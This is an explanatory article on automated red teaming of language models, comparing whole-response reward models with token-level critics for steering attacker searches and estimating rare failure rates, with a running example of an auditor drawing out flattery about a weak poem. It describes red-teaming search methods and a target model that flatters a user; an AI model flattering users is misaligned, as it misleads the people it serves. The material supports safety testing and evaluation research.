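# Token-level critics and whole-response scores in adversarial search against language models

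## What is being scored when one model searches for another's failures?

Red teaming is the practice of searching for inputs that make a system fail, so that its developers can fix the fault before users run into it. People at first red-teamed language models by hand, writing awkward questions and reading the replies. Automated red teaming gives most of that work to other programs. One language model writes the questions, the model under test answers them, and a third program grades the answers. The search then uses the grades to choose which questions to keep and build on.

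The model under test is usually called the target model. The model that writes prompts or conversation turns for it is usually called the attacker model, or the auditor when the search is for misaligned behaviour in general rather than for one forbidden kind of output. The judge is a classifier, or a language model prompted with grading instructions, that rates whether or how strongly a response shows the behaviour sought. All the search's information about the target comes through the judge, so the judge's mistakes carry over into the results.

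### The loop, in 2022 and now

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) built an early version of the loop around a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. Their attacker generated hundreds of thousands of questions, and the chatbot replied to each. The judge, written r(x, y) for a question x and a reply y, could be just a few lines of code that look for a social security number. To detect offensive language, they trained a smaller language model as a classifier.

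The researchers used the scores in several ways. They put earlier questions back into the attacker's prompt as examples, choosing each with a probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r was the reply's score and T was 0.1. A question whose reply scored 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times more likely to be chosen than one whose reply scored 0.1. They also trained the attacker on the questions that had worked. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the attacker's weights towards whatever earns a higher score. They added a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, which was meant to stop the attacker from repeating a single winning question.

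Petri, a present-day descendant of this approach, is an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025 and handed to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in 2026. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used it in alignment assessments of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A run begins with a seed, an instruction that describes what to test. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* comes with more than 170 seeds. The auditor then holds a multi-turn conversation with the target. The moves Anthropic lists include sending a message, setting the system message (the standing instructions that the target reads first), inventing tools and their results, rolling the conversation back to an earlier point, and prefilling, or writing the opening words of the target's reply. At the end, a judge model rates the transcript on scales from 0.0 to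 1.0.

Selection now happens during the conversation. Perez and colleagues compared questions after the replies had come in, whereas Petri's auditor can abandon a line of talk halfway and try another from the same point. To do this well, it has to estimate how an unfinished conversation is likely to turn out.

Suppose the auditor is trying to elicit flattery. It plays a user who has written a weak poem and asks for an opinion. The target offers mild criticism. The user mentions spending months on the poem, and a turn later asks whether to send it to a publisher. The judge gives a score near 1 if the target ends up calling the poem brilliant and near 0 if it stays honest. The first two exchanges may contain no flattery, though one of them may be the main reason the target flatters the user later.

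### Steering the attacker and steering the target

The search in the poem audit varies only what the auditor writes as the user. The target's output distribution, meaning the probability it gives to each possible reply, stays as its developers left it.

Other work holds the conversation fixed and measures how often the target gushes in reply, since the target picks its words partly at random and can answer differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) treat the distribution of inputs and the distribution of outputs as two separate axes of safety evaluation. They define the risk of a single query as the probability that the judge flags a random reply to it.

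Repeating the same question is an inefficient way to estimate that probability when gushing is rare. If the target gushes once in 10,000 replies, 10,000 replies contain one example on average, and more than a third of the time they contain none. So researchers steer the target's output instead. They sample from an altered copy of the target that gushes readily, then weight each reply to correct for the alteration. If the copy is 500 times more likely than the real target to write a certain gushing reply, that reply counts as 1/500 of a hit. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Angell and colleagues make the copy by adding a vector to the target's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes as it reads and writes. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, perturb the target's weights. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024),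 in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, intervene while the replies are still incomplete, dropping unpromising ones and duplicating the rest.

Searching for inputs and sampling from an altered copy of the target are easy to confuse, because both produce examples of bad behaviour and both are described as search, but confusing them leads to substantial mistakes. An input that draws out flattery shows that the failure exists but, as Yang and colleagues point out, does not by itself show how often it occurs. A flattering reply from an altered copy shows even less about the real target until someone has done the reweighting. Petri's prefill move is a borderline case, because the auditor writes the first words of the reply and the audit then measures how the target continues from a point it may almost never have reached unaided.

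Red-teaming methods can also help estimate how likely a failure is. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses importance sampling over inputs, and any red-teaming method can supply the samples if one can compute the importance ratios.

The two kinds of steering also need different access to the target. Perez and colleagues assumed no access to the target's internals, so a tester who can only send messages and read replies can run their loop. That tester usually cannot do importance sampling over the target's output, because that requires the probability of each sampled reply under both the real target and the copy.

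| What the search steers | What it needs from the target | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's prompts or turns | Text replies, as many as the budget allows | Inputs that bring out the behaviour |
| The target's output, through an altered copy (Angell and colleagues; Yang and colleagues) | The probability of each reply, plus activations or weights to build the copy | The failure rate for one fixed input |
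| The target's output, by resampling unfinished replies (Zhao and colleagues) | Next-token probabilities at every step | Samples of rare replies and, with a yes-or-no judge, the failure rate |

*Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) does not fit this division cleanly, because it steers only the auditor's turns but ranks the resulting branches by a score read from the target's activations.

### The search as a decision process

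Jao and Lampinen describe an audit as a Markov decision process, the standard way in reinforcement learning to describe problems in which one choice leads to the next. The state is the conversation so far, and the action is the auditor's next message. The transition to a new state is the target's reply, which is random, so the same message can get different replies. The reward is the judge's score.

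When the search steers the target's output, the same four parts are defined over tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The transition just appends that token to the text. The reward comes after the last token.

In both cases the search would like to know one thing about an unfinished piece of text, and that is its value:

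V(prefix) = E[final judge score | prefix]

The prefix is the part of the prompt, response or conversation written so far, and E is the average over all possible continuations, weighted by probability. Suppose that after two exchanges in the poem audit, 30% of continuations end in gushing praise that scores 0.9 and the other 70% end in honest comment that scores 0.1. The value is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. A second branch, in which the user opened differently, has a 60% chance of ending in praise, so its value is 0.58. The search should keep the second branch, even though a judge reading the two transcripts at this point would find no flattery in either.

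The value of a prefix depends on how the auditor continues from it. The same prefix has a different value if the auditor keeps pressing than if it changes the subject. A value is therefore defined only for a stated way of continuing, and one calculated for one auditor may not hold for another.

Where the judge answers only yes or no, the value is simply the probability of failure from here. At the empty prefix, before the target has written anything, it equals the failure rate for that prompt. Yang and colleagues write out the recursion that links one token to the next:

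V(prefix) = Σ p(u | prefix) × V(prefix + u)

The sum runs over every token u that could come next, and p is the target's probability of choosing it. Working backwards from the finished responses is possible in principle, but there are far too many of them to do so in practice. Even GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by present standards, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10^47 possible ten-token outputs.

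A tester can estimate a prefix's expected score by finishing the prefix many times and averaging the judge's scores. Each completion is called a rollout. Alternatively, the tester can train a model to predict this average from the prefix alone. Such a model is a learned value function, or critic, and a token-level critic gives an estimate after every token.

### Three grains of score

The coarsest score covers a finished response. Its usual learned form is the reward model, a language model with a small added layer that turns a prompt and a complete response into one number. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard training method, which rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preference. The data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a note of which one the annotator preferred (for the poem audit, which one flatters more). The model gives each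 response a score r, and the gap between the scores becomes a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, which raises the scores of preferred responses and lowers those of rejected ones.

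The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the loss also does not determine how scores on different prompts compare. Much of a red-teaming search consists of comparing prompts, which makes relying on these scores risky. A judge that grades each transcript against a fixed rubric avoids this particular problem.

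A turn-level score is given once per exchange, so the poem audit would get three. The score may grade the exchange that has just ended (for example, how flattering the reply was), or it may forecast how the conversation will end. Only the forecast is a value in the sense above. Process reward models, which grade each step of a model's written reasoning, raise the same issue. Lambert notes that their labels record whether a step is correct, not necessarily whether the solution is on the right path.

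Token-level scores are the most fine-grained, and they can apply to either model's tokens. A critic may score the target's reply as it is generated, or the attacker's message before the target receives it. For instance, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, give the attacker one critic for its strategy over whole turns and another for the tokens of each message.

### What the search does with a score

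Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a score, and it requires only whole-response scores. It draws N complete candidates, scores each once and keeps the highest-scoring one, such as the most flattering of sixteen finished conversations.

Beam search keeps a fixed number of unfinished candidates, extends each in several ways, scores the extensions and keeps only the best few before extending again. With four unfinished conversations and two possible next messages for each, it scores eight extensions and keeps four. Beam search is a kind of tree search, which also includes methods that return to a branch they had left, as Petri's auditor does when it rolls back. All of these methods need a score that is informative before a candidate is finished.

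Resampling resembles beam search, except that it chooses which partial responses to keep at random. Zhao and colleagues extend a set of partial responses in parallel and estimate the value of each with a twist function, which at its best equals the V of the formula above, up to a constant. When the target itself supplies the next tokens, each response gets a weight equal to its new value divided by its old one. The method then draws a new set at random in proportion to the weights, so a response whose prospects have just improved may appear several times, and one whose prospects have collapsed tends to vanish. If the weights are carried through to the end, the estimate of the overall failure rate is unbiased even when the twist functions are poor, though it may be very noisy. Beam search offers no such guarantee, because it permanently discards branches that the score wrongly ranks low.

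Reinforcement learning uses the score to change the attacker itself. If the only feedback is the judge's verdict on the finished conversation, the reward is sparse, and training must divide that one number among all the earlier turns and tokens, which is known as the credit assignment problem. A critic can help supply feedback at intermediate points, which makes the reward dense. If a message about the months of work raises the expected score from 0.34 to 0.58, it is credited with 0.24, whatever happens afterwards.

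Papers mostly report the outcome as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the judge records a success within a stated number of attempts. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) counts a case as a success if at least one attack on it succeeds. This rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. If expected attack success, the average result of a single random reply, is 1% for the poem conversation, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 63%.

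## Why can a whole-response score mislead a search before the response is finished?

Beam search and related methods need to score unfinished responses, and the most readily available scorer is usually an ordinary reward model. A tester can run that model on the first ten tokens of a reply and get a score, but the score may be meaningless because the model was trained on finished responses.

### What an early score is worth

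Suppose a tester is looking for a failure in a target model whose replies are 200 tokens long. One in 100 openings (the first 10 tokens) leads to the failure 10% of the time, and the others never do. A random reply therefore fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. A tester who samples and grades complete replies needs about 1,000 of them, or 200,000 tokens, per failure.

With a perfect critic, the tester can generate only openings until it finds a good one, which takes about 100 attempts (1,000 tokens). It then needs about ten completions of 190 tokens each (1,900 tokens) to produce one failure. The total is 2,900 tokens, 69 times fewer than without the critic, not counting the computation needed to run it. Nearly all of the reduction comes from abandoning bad replies after 10 tokens instead of 200.

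If the score at token 10 is unrelated to what follows, the search can do worse than blind sampling. Suppose a beam search scores 100 openings, only one of which can lead to the failure, and keeps the one with the highest score. With a meaningless score, it discards the right opening 99 times out of 100, and after that no number of completions will produce the failure.

A critic can also be mostly right and still raise many false alarms. Suppose it recognises every good opening but wrongly flags 1% of the bad ones. Among 10,000 openings, 100 of them good, it raises 100 correct flags and 99 false ones, so about half of its flags are wrong. If the tester writes ten completions for every flagged opening, the number of tokens needed per failure rises from 2,900 to about 4,800, which is still low. The share of false flags grows as failures get rarer. With one good opening in 10,000, 99% of the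 critic's flags are wrong, but the search still needs only about 292,000 tokens per failure, compared with 20 million for blind sampling.

Even a perfect critic sometimes doesn't help the search. Suppose the last token alone decides whether the reply fails. Every prefix up to token 199 then has the same value, one in 1,000, so the critic's scores don't help the tester choose between prefixes. The tester can still save tokens without a critic by writing one reply up to its last token and redrawing that token 1,000 times.

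### The theorem

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, examined methods that use a reward model to steer a language model while it writes, without retraining it. At each step such a method takes a handful of likely next tokens, scores the prefix with each of them added, and picks one with probability proportional to

p(token | prefix) × e^(β × r(prefix + token))

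Here p is the language model's own probability, r is the reward, and β sets how much weight the reward gets. ARGS, a method that Khanov, Burapacheep and Li published in 2024, computes r by running a full-response reward model on the unfinished text.

The paper's first theorem states that a reward model which minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on full sequences may assign any value to a partial one. The score of any prefix can be written as the sum of a reward for each of its tokens. Training determines the total for the finished response, but not how it is divided among the tokens. If a three-token response should score 6, the token rewards could be 2, 2 and 2, or 10, −9 and 5, or 0, 0 and 6. The score after two tokens would then be 4, 1 or 0, but the training loss would be the same because it depends only on the total.

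The split 0, 0 and 6 is the extreme case. If every unfinished prefix scores zero, the factor e^(β × r) equals 1 for every candidate token, and the formula gives back the language model's own probabilities. The tester in the worked example would therefore score every token, but the scores would not guide decoding until the last token, when almost nothing is left to choose.

The theorem establishes only a possibility. Its counting argument treats each prefix's score as free to take any value, but in a real network the same weights score both prefixes and finished responses. The network processes a prefix as a short response that ends abruptly, so what it learned about finished responses might carry over. The theorem shows that the loss does not guarantee this, and only experiments can show how often it happens.

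### Late scores and undefined scores

Calling a whole-response score "coarse" can mean one of two things. The first is that the feedback arrives late. The score is sound, but the search must finish a response to get it and then divide one number among 200 tokens. The second is that the score is undefined on prefixes. The search can compute a number at any point in the response, but training has not established what that number means for unfinished text.

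Late feedback makes a search slow, but more computing can make up for it. In the worked example, 200,000 tokens are enough to find a failure without any early score. More computing does not help if the search has already discarded the good opening because it relied on a score that is undefined for unfinished text. Reducing one problem can bring back the other, as happens in Transfer-Q, another steering method. It writes out a continuation for each candidate token before scoring it, which is far slower. To save time, it stops each continuation after 20 tokens, so its reward model usually still scores unfinished text.

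### What reward models do with half a response

Rashid and colleagues took 40 pairs of summaries, left a quarter of the pairs whole and cut the rest at 25%, 50% or 75% of their length. Two volunteers chose the more promising summary in each pair. Their choices matched the rankings of a full-response reward model on 80% of the whole pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the cut pairs, where chance would give 50%. With only about ten pairs at each length, this is very weak evidence.

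Much larger tests gave similar results. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained seven standard reward models of different sizes and types, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on a public set of 80,000 preference pairs, holding back a tenth for testing. The models picked the preferred response 84% to 94% of the time when given complete responses, but only 48% to 60% of the time when given the first half of each. The two largest models did best on the half responses, at 60%.

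Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *From Outcomes to Processes*. They tested full-response reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of paired replies that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. The models gave the higher score to the prefix of the preferred reply in 57% of pairs after 5 tokens and 60% after 50. The researchers also had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, in place of human annotators, judge which prefix was better as it stood. The reward models agreed with these judgements more than 65% of the time at every length.

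So the early scores do carry some information. A full-response model seems to measure roughly how good the text looks so far, while a search needs a prediction of how good the finished response will be. These can differ greatly early on. When the two language models judged 5-token prefixes, their choices matched the eventual winner less than 45% of the time.

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports a much more favorable result for ordinary reward models. It cuts responses into fixed-length blocks and compares a reward model's score after each block with its final score. Over 50 prompts from HH-RLHF, the correlation was 0.51 after one block and 0.97 after three. If these figures pool different prompts, part of the correlation may arise because some prompts get high scores throughout, which does not help a search choose between two openings to the same prompt. The correlation is also weakest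 after the first block, when stopping would save the most computation. Still, 0.51 is well above zero, and a search that waited for the third block might do quite well with an off-the-shelf model.

### A loss for every prefix length

The remedy that Rashid and colleagues propose is to train the reward model on prefixes directly. For each length i they cut both responses of a preference pair to their first i tokens and apply the usual loss:

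L_i = −log σ(r(first i tokens of the winner) − r(first i tokens of the loser))

where σ is the Bradley-Terry function that turns a gap in scores into a probability. The prefix simply inherits the label of the response it came from. Nobody asks annotators to compare fragments, which people find hard. The researchers call the method PARGS. Training on every prefix would be slow, so they sample some. On summaries, a prefix set one and a half times the size of the original data did nearly as well as any larger one.

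Their Lemma 2 states what the training achieves, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model:

σ(r(prefix A) − r(prefix B)) = P(the response that began with A beats the one that began with B)

The score now measures how good the responses that start with a prefix tend to be. If A scores 0.85 more than B, responses that start with A beat those that start with B about 70% of the time. Like the values in the previous section, this depends on how the prefixes are continued, and here they are continued as in the preference data.

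The lemma guarantees a correct ranking of two prefixes, but the gap between their scores can be small. If an annotator in the worked example always picks a failure over a harmless reply and chooses at random between two harmless ones, a reply from the good opening beats a reply from a bad one 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% of the time, so the ideal gap in scores is only 0.2. A beam search that ranks openings by score would still put the good one on top, but a sampler that uses the score in the steering formula benefits much less. If the opening is treated as a single choice and β = 2, the setting Rashid and colleagues list for dialogue, the sampler's chance of picking the good opening rises from 1% to about 1.5%.

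The remedy has another price, which the paper's third theorem sets out. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to fine-tune a model on a reward, has a known ideal solution: each finished response y gets a probability proportional to p(y) × e^(β × r(y)). Sampling from this one token at a time requires, for every candidate token, the total weight of all possible endings, and the number of endings grows exponentially with length. (The twist functions of Zhao and colleagues estimate that total.) PARGS uses the prefix's own reward instead. The theorem shows that its probability for the next token is then proportional to a ratio:

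π_i(first i tokens) / π_(i−1)(first i − 1 tokens)

where π_i is the policy that RLHF would produce if responses stopped at token i. The policies for different lengths disagree with one another about the early tokens, so PARGS as a whole matches no single RLHF policy.

This hardly matters to a tester who wants one example of a failure, but a tester who wants a failure rate has to reweight the samples, because they come from a distribution that nobody chose. PARGS also considers only the ten most likely tokens at each step, so it can never produce a reply that contains a token outside the top ten, and reweighting can't correct for those missing replies.

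### How well the remedy worked

Rashid and colleagues tested PARGS on Reddit post summaries (the TL;DR dataset, with GPT-2 Large), dialogue (HH-RLHF, with Llama 2 7B) and general instructions (UltraFeedback, with Zephyr 7B). A separate full-response reward model graded 100 outputs per task. The table gives average rewards, with standard errors between roughly 0.1 and 0.3. Rewards are comparable within a column but not across columns.

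| Method | How it uses a reward model | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Not at all | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| ARGS | Full-response model, on prefixes | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | Prefix-trained model, on prefixes | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | Full-response model, on finished responses | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

Comparing PARGS with ARGS tests the theorem. PARGS, the prefix-trained model, is clearly better on summaries, where GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred its output 73% of the time. Its advantage on UltraFeedback is small (p = 0.04), and the difference on dialogue could easily be chance (p = 0.46). In an English-to-German translation test, ARGS scored 29.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, compared with 31.7 for no guidance and 33.2 for PARGS. Bad guidance may be worse than none, but the scores have errors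 of about 3.5 points, which is more than the 2.3-point gap between ARGS and no guidance.

On summaries, PARGS also beat DPO (0.81), which fine-tunes the language model directly on preference pairs, and came close to PPO (2.41), the usual method for retraining it with reinforcement learning. Controlled Decoding, which learns prefix values from the model's own continuations, scored only 0.32.

The last row of the table weakens the case for scoring early. Best-of-10 uses the whole-response model on finished text, as its developers intended, and wins by a wide margin on two of the three tasks. GPT-4's judgments also favored best-of-10. PARGS won only 36% of the dialogue comparisons against it and 29% of those on UltraFeedback, with ties in another 11% and 19%. Best-of-10 has to write ten responses for each one it keeps, so the two methods don't use equal compute. But when one reply in ten is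 already good, there is little need to predict which opening will lead to it. In the worked example, only one reply in 1,000 is a hit, so best-of-10 would nearly always fail to find one.

### The average ending or the best one

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, prove that PARGS, an earlier remedy from largely the same group, can rank the beginning of the best possible response below the beginning of a worse one. Their example needs only three comparisons. The best response beats a decent one, and the decent one beats two poor responses that share their opening with the best. That shared opening has won one comparison out of three, while the decent response's opening has won two, so PARGS scores the shared opening lower. PARGS learns how often each opening wins in the data, which depends partly on which other responses annotators happened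 to see.

They show that Controlled Decoding has the same weakness. Suppose one opening leads to a response worth 6 or to one worth −6, with equal probability, and another always leads to a response worth 4. The average values are 0 and 4, so the method picks the safe opening and never finds the 6. The 2025 paper proposes a model named FaRMA, which values a prefix by its best completion:

V(prefix) = max over next tokens u of V(prefix + u)

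An ideal FaRMA never ranks a prefix of the best response below any other prefix. On TL;DR summaries, with a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, FaRMA's average reward was 2.05, compared with 1.56 for PARGS, 1.46 for ARGS and 1.15 for Controlled Decoding. On dialogue, it was 1.80, compared with 1.63 for PARGS. PARGS beat ARGS on summaries by only 0.10, which is less than the standard error, compared with 0.79 in the 2024 paper. The benefit of training on prefixes evidently varies a good deal with the models.

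In red teaming, when the target writes the rest of the response by itself, an opening's average score across possible endings is a better guide than its maximum. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so almost every opening has some ending that the judge would flag. If openings were valued by their highest-scoring endings, nearly all of those in the worked example would look equally promising, including those from which the target would practically never fail. The maximum suits a search that controls every token and is meant to find the single highest-scoring text.

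Many searches fall in between, drawing several completions and keeping the best. With two draws from the risky opening, the best completion is worth 3 on average, still less than the safe opening's 4. With three draws it is worth 4.5, so the risky opening becomes the right choice. The correct value of a prefix therefore depends on how many attempts the search can make, as does the attack success rate.

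### Reward models that do score prefixes

The theorem covers reward models whose prefix scores are free to vary, so a different design can escape it. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, still train on preferences between whole responses, but they build the reward model as a language model and define the reward as a log probability:

r(y) = Σ log q(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

The probabilities q must add up to 1 at every step, so the probability of a prefix equals the total probability of all its completions. The full-response scores therefore determine the prefix scores, and splits like 10, −9 and 5 are no longer possible. The researchers prove that this form can express any preference that an ordinary reward model can, because it changes each score by an amount that depends only on the prompt, which cancels in the pairwise loss.

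The resulting prefix score adds up good endings whether or not the target would ever write them, so it is not the expected judge score that a red-teaming search would ideally use. It still worked well for steering. On 300 prompts from HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's replies 65% of the time and ARGS's replies 26% of the time. ARGS's replies often became gibberish as they got longer. GenARM also beat best-of-16 on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 test prompts, with language models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Good enough prefix scores can therefore beat whole-response scores even on everyday tasks.

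Nikulkov's remedy keeps the ordinary reward model and adds two terms to its loss. One pulls the score at each token towards the final score, and the other pulls it towards the score at the next token. A model minimizes the first term by predicting the average final score given the text so far, which is the V of the previous section with the reward model replacing the judge. Accuracy halfway through a response rose from 60% to 89% in the largest model, but only from 52% to 58% in one of the smaller ones. Accuracy on complete responses stayed within about half a point of the original in all seven models. In one test, however, giving the first extra term too much weight cut accuracy on complete responses from 93% to 73%.

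Nikulkov illustrates the result with a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers. When the response gives 10 instead of 8, the new model's score drops sharply at that token, while the standard model's score fluctuates throughout the response. Nikulkov also reports that the scores only approximate the averages they should equal, with larger errors on shorter prefixes. This is a drawback for a search, which saves the most computation by stopping early.

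*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the score of a partly written solution as the probability that the final answer will be correct, which is closer to what a tester needs. The model learns this probability from a limited number of rollouts, which can mislead it. In the worked example, ten completions of the good opening contain no failure 35% of the time, and training on such a sample would teach the model that the opening is worthless.

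Apart from the work of Zhao and colleagues, the experiments in this section steered models towards answers that people like or that are correct. They show that a reward model can learn to score prefixes, but not that it can do so for a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies, where nearly all the training examples would be harmless.

### Why the finished response still needs its own score

A good prefix score does not replace the whole-response score at the end of the search. Xie and colleagues trained a scorer on prefixes and used it instead of the original full-response model to choose the winner in best-of-N. The average reward of the chosen responses fell in all four settings, for example from 3.50 to 3.24 with 64 candidates and Llama 3 8B. However, the reward measure may favour the original model, and GPT-4 rated the prefix scorer's choices higher in three of the four settings. This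 evidence alone would not settle which scorer chooses better final responses.

The better argument is that the two scores measure different things. A prefix score is a forecast, and a correct forecast can still precede a harmless reply. The critic was right to flag the good opening, even though nine out of ten of its completions are harmless. A reply can also start badly and retract everything in its last sentence. Whether the target failed depends on the finished text, and a whole-response model is trained on finished texts.

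The search also makes the critic's errors matter more, because it selects for high scores and therefore favors openings that the critic scores too high. Judging the finished reply separately catches these errors. In the version of the example with false alarms, the critic flags about 2% of all openings, while the target fails in 0.1% of its replies. A tester who counted flags as failures would overstate the failure rate twentyfold.

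## How is a token-level critic trained and used to steer generation?

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple way to build a token-level critic. The researchers freeze the language model that writes the text (the base model) and train a separate network, the prefix scorer, to read a partial response and predict the average reward if the base model finishes it unaided. They then use these predictions to steer what the base model writes next. They wanted longer, more helpful and less harmful replies, but the procedure is the same with a judge that gives high scores to failures.

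### Two ways to learn the values

The simpler way is regression on rollouts. The base model writes complete responses to a set of training prompts, a reward model scores each response, and that score r becomes the label for every prefix of the response. The loss for one response is

L = ½ Σ (V(first t tokens) − r)²

where the sum runs over every length t. Most of these labels are wrong individually. If an opening leads to a failure 10% of the time, about one response in ten labels it 1 and the rest label it 0. But the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average label, 0.1, which is the correct value. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, training on the noisy labels settles at a point where training on the true values would also settle. The proof requires that the base model wrote the responses, because a value depends on which model finishes the text.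 The method adapts FUDGE, which Yang and Klein published in 2021, so the researchers call it CD-FUDGE.

Their own method, CD-Q, takes its labels from the token-by-token recursion for V, known as the Bellman recursion. Suppose a target's reply to the weak poem begins "Your poem is", and only three tokens can follow. The base model writes "decent" 70% of the time, "lovely" 25% and "extraordinary" 5%, and the critic currently gives the three longer prefixes values of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. The label for "Your poem is" is then

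0.70 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.215

Training moves the critic's estimate for the shorter prefix towards this number, while holding the number fixed. The reward model labels only finished responses.

Rollout labels are correct on average but noisy. For an opening whose true value is 0.1, the average of ten rollouts has a standard error of 0.095, almost as large as the value. The Bellman label averages over the possible next tokens, which removes the noise from sampling just one, but its accuracy depends on the value estimates it uses. Those estimates are arbitrary early in training, and the effect of real outcomes spreads only gradually from the last token back to the first. CD-Q can learn from text from any source, as long as the tester has access to the base model's next-token probabilities.

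In one experiment, which rewarded long replies, CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier than CD-Q's. On HH-RLHF, however, both critics had the same accuracy. Given pairs of complete responses, each picked the preferred one 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied their labels. A perfect critic would match its reward model on a complete response, because nothing remains to predict. Both critics had therefore lost a good deal of the reward model's information even where their task was easiest.

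### From values to token probabilities

To steer the base model, Mudgal and colleagues put the critic's value in place of the reward in the steering formula of the previous section:

new probability ∝ p(token | prefix) × e^(β × V(prefix + token))

| Next token | Value | Unsteered | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| decent | 0.1 | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| lovely | 0.4 | 25% | 32% | 25% |
| extraordinary | 0.9 | 5% | 18% | 60% |

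At β = 5 the average value rises from 0.215 to 0.65. According to the paper's main theorem, these probabilities uniquely maximise β times the rise in average value, minus the KL divergence from the base model. The KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, is 1.25 here. No other set of probabilities over the three tokens reaches an average of 0.65 with a smaller divergence.

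The formula accounts for steering only the next token. V is the average outcome if the base model writes everything after that token unsteered. In practice the steering continues, so the real average is usually higher. V is exactly right for a tester who steers only the opening and lets the target finish.

The formula also responds weakly to small values, such as the probabilities of rare failures. In the worked example of the previous section, one opening in 100 leads to the failure 10% of the time and the others never do. If the critic estimates these probabilities correctly and the tester treats the opening as a single choice, β = 2 raises the chance of picking that opening from 1% to only 1.2%. The tester needs a β of 46 to pick it half the time.

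### Scoring blocks of tokens

In the blockwise variant, the base model writes K continuations of M tokens each, the critic scores them, and the search keeps the highest-scoring one and repeats. When a block is a whole response, this is best-of-N with the critic as the scorer.

The experiments used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, as both the base model and the starting point for the critic. When the reward was length, blockwise CD-Q with K = 6 gave about the same lengths, at about the same KL divergence, as best-of-50. This is plausible because, by the paper's bound, each choice among K blocks adds at most ln K − (K − 1)/K to the divergence. That is 0.96 for six candidates and 2.93 for 50, so three successive choices among six have about the same bound as one choice among 50.

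Fine-grained control did less well on helpfulness and harmlessness. With a larger PaLM 2 model as judge, token-by-token steering improved little on the fine-tuning baselines. Blockwise steering improved on them substantially, but best-of-K was better still. On summaries, blockwise CD-Q beat the one fine-tuning method in the comparison but again did worse than best-of-K. Larger blocks worked better, up to 32 tokens, the largest size tested. A critic this inaccurate evidently works better when it is used less often and later in the response.

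Without retraining, the critic steered two other PaLM 2 models about as well as best-of-K did. This is encouraging for testers who want to reuse a critic, though length and general helpfulness probably depend less on the particular model than rare failures do.

### Sampling failures in their natural proportions

A tester who wants to know what a target's failures look like needs a fair sample of them. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, the resampling method of Zhao and colleagues, starts from a definition of that sample:

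σ(response) = p(response) × φ(response) / Z

Here p is the base model's probability, φ is a "potential" that scores the finished response, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a yes-or-no judge, φ is 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else. Then σ is the base model's distribution restricted to failures, and Z is the failure rate.

To write a response from σ one token at a time, the sampler needs the twist function, ψ(prefix). The best ψ is, up to a constant, the value function V with φ as the final score. The best next-token probabilities are then proportional to p(token) × ψ(prefix + token), with no exponential. If the values in the poem example are probabilities that the judge will flag the reply, this rule picks "decent" 33% of the time, "lovely" 47% and "extraordinary" 21%, which are the three tokens' shares among the target's real failures. The exponential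 formula with β = 5 picks "extraordinary" 60% of the time because it is designed to raise the score. In the rare-failure example, p × ψ picks the good opening every time.

### Why poor twists leave the estimate unbiased

When the base model supplies the tokens, the weight at each step is the new twist divided by the old one, with φ on top at the last step. Multiplied together, the weights of a three-token response are

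ψ₁ × (ψ₂ / ψ₁) × (φ / ψ₂) = φ

The twists cancel when the weights are multiplied across steps, leaving only the judge's score. Resampling doesn't change any response's expected contribution, because a partial response with three times the average weight gets three copies on average, and the method keeps each round's average weight as a multiplier. The estimate of Z is the product of these averages.

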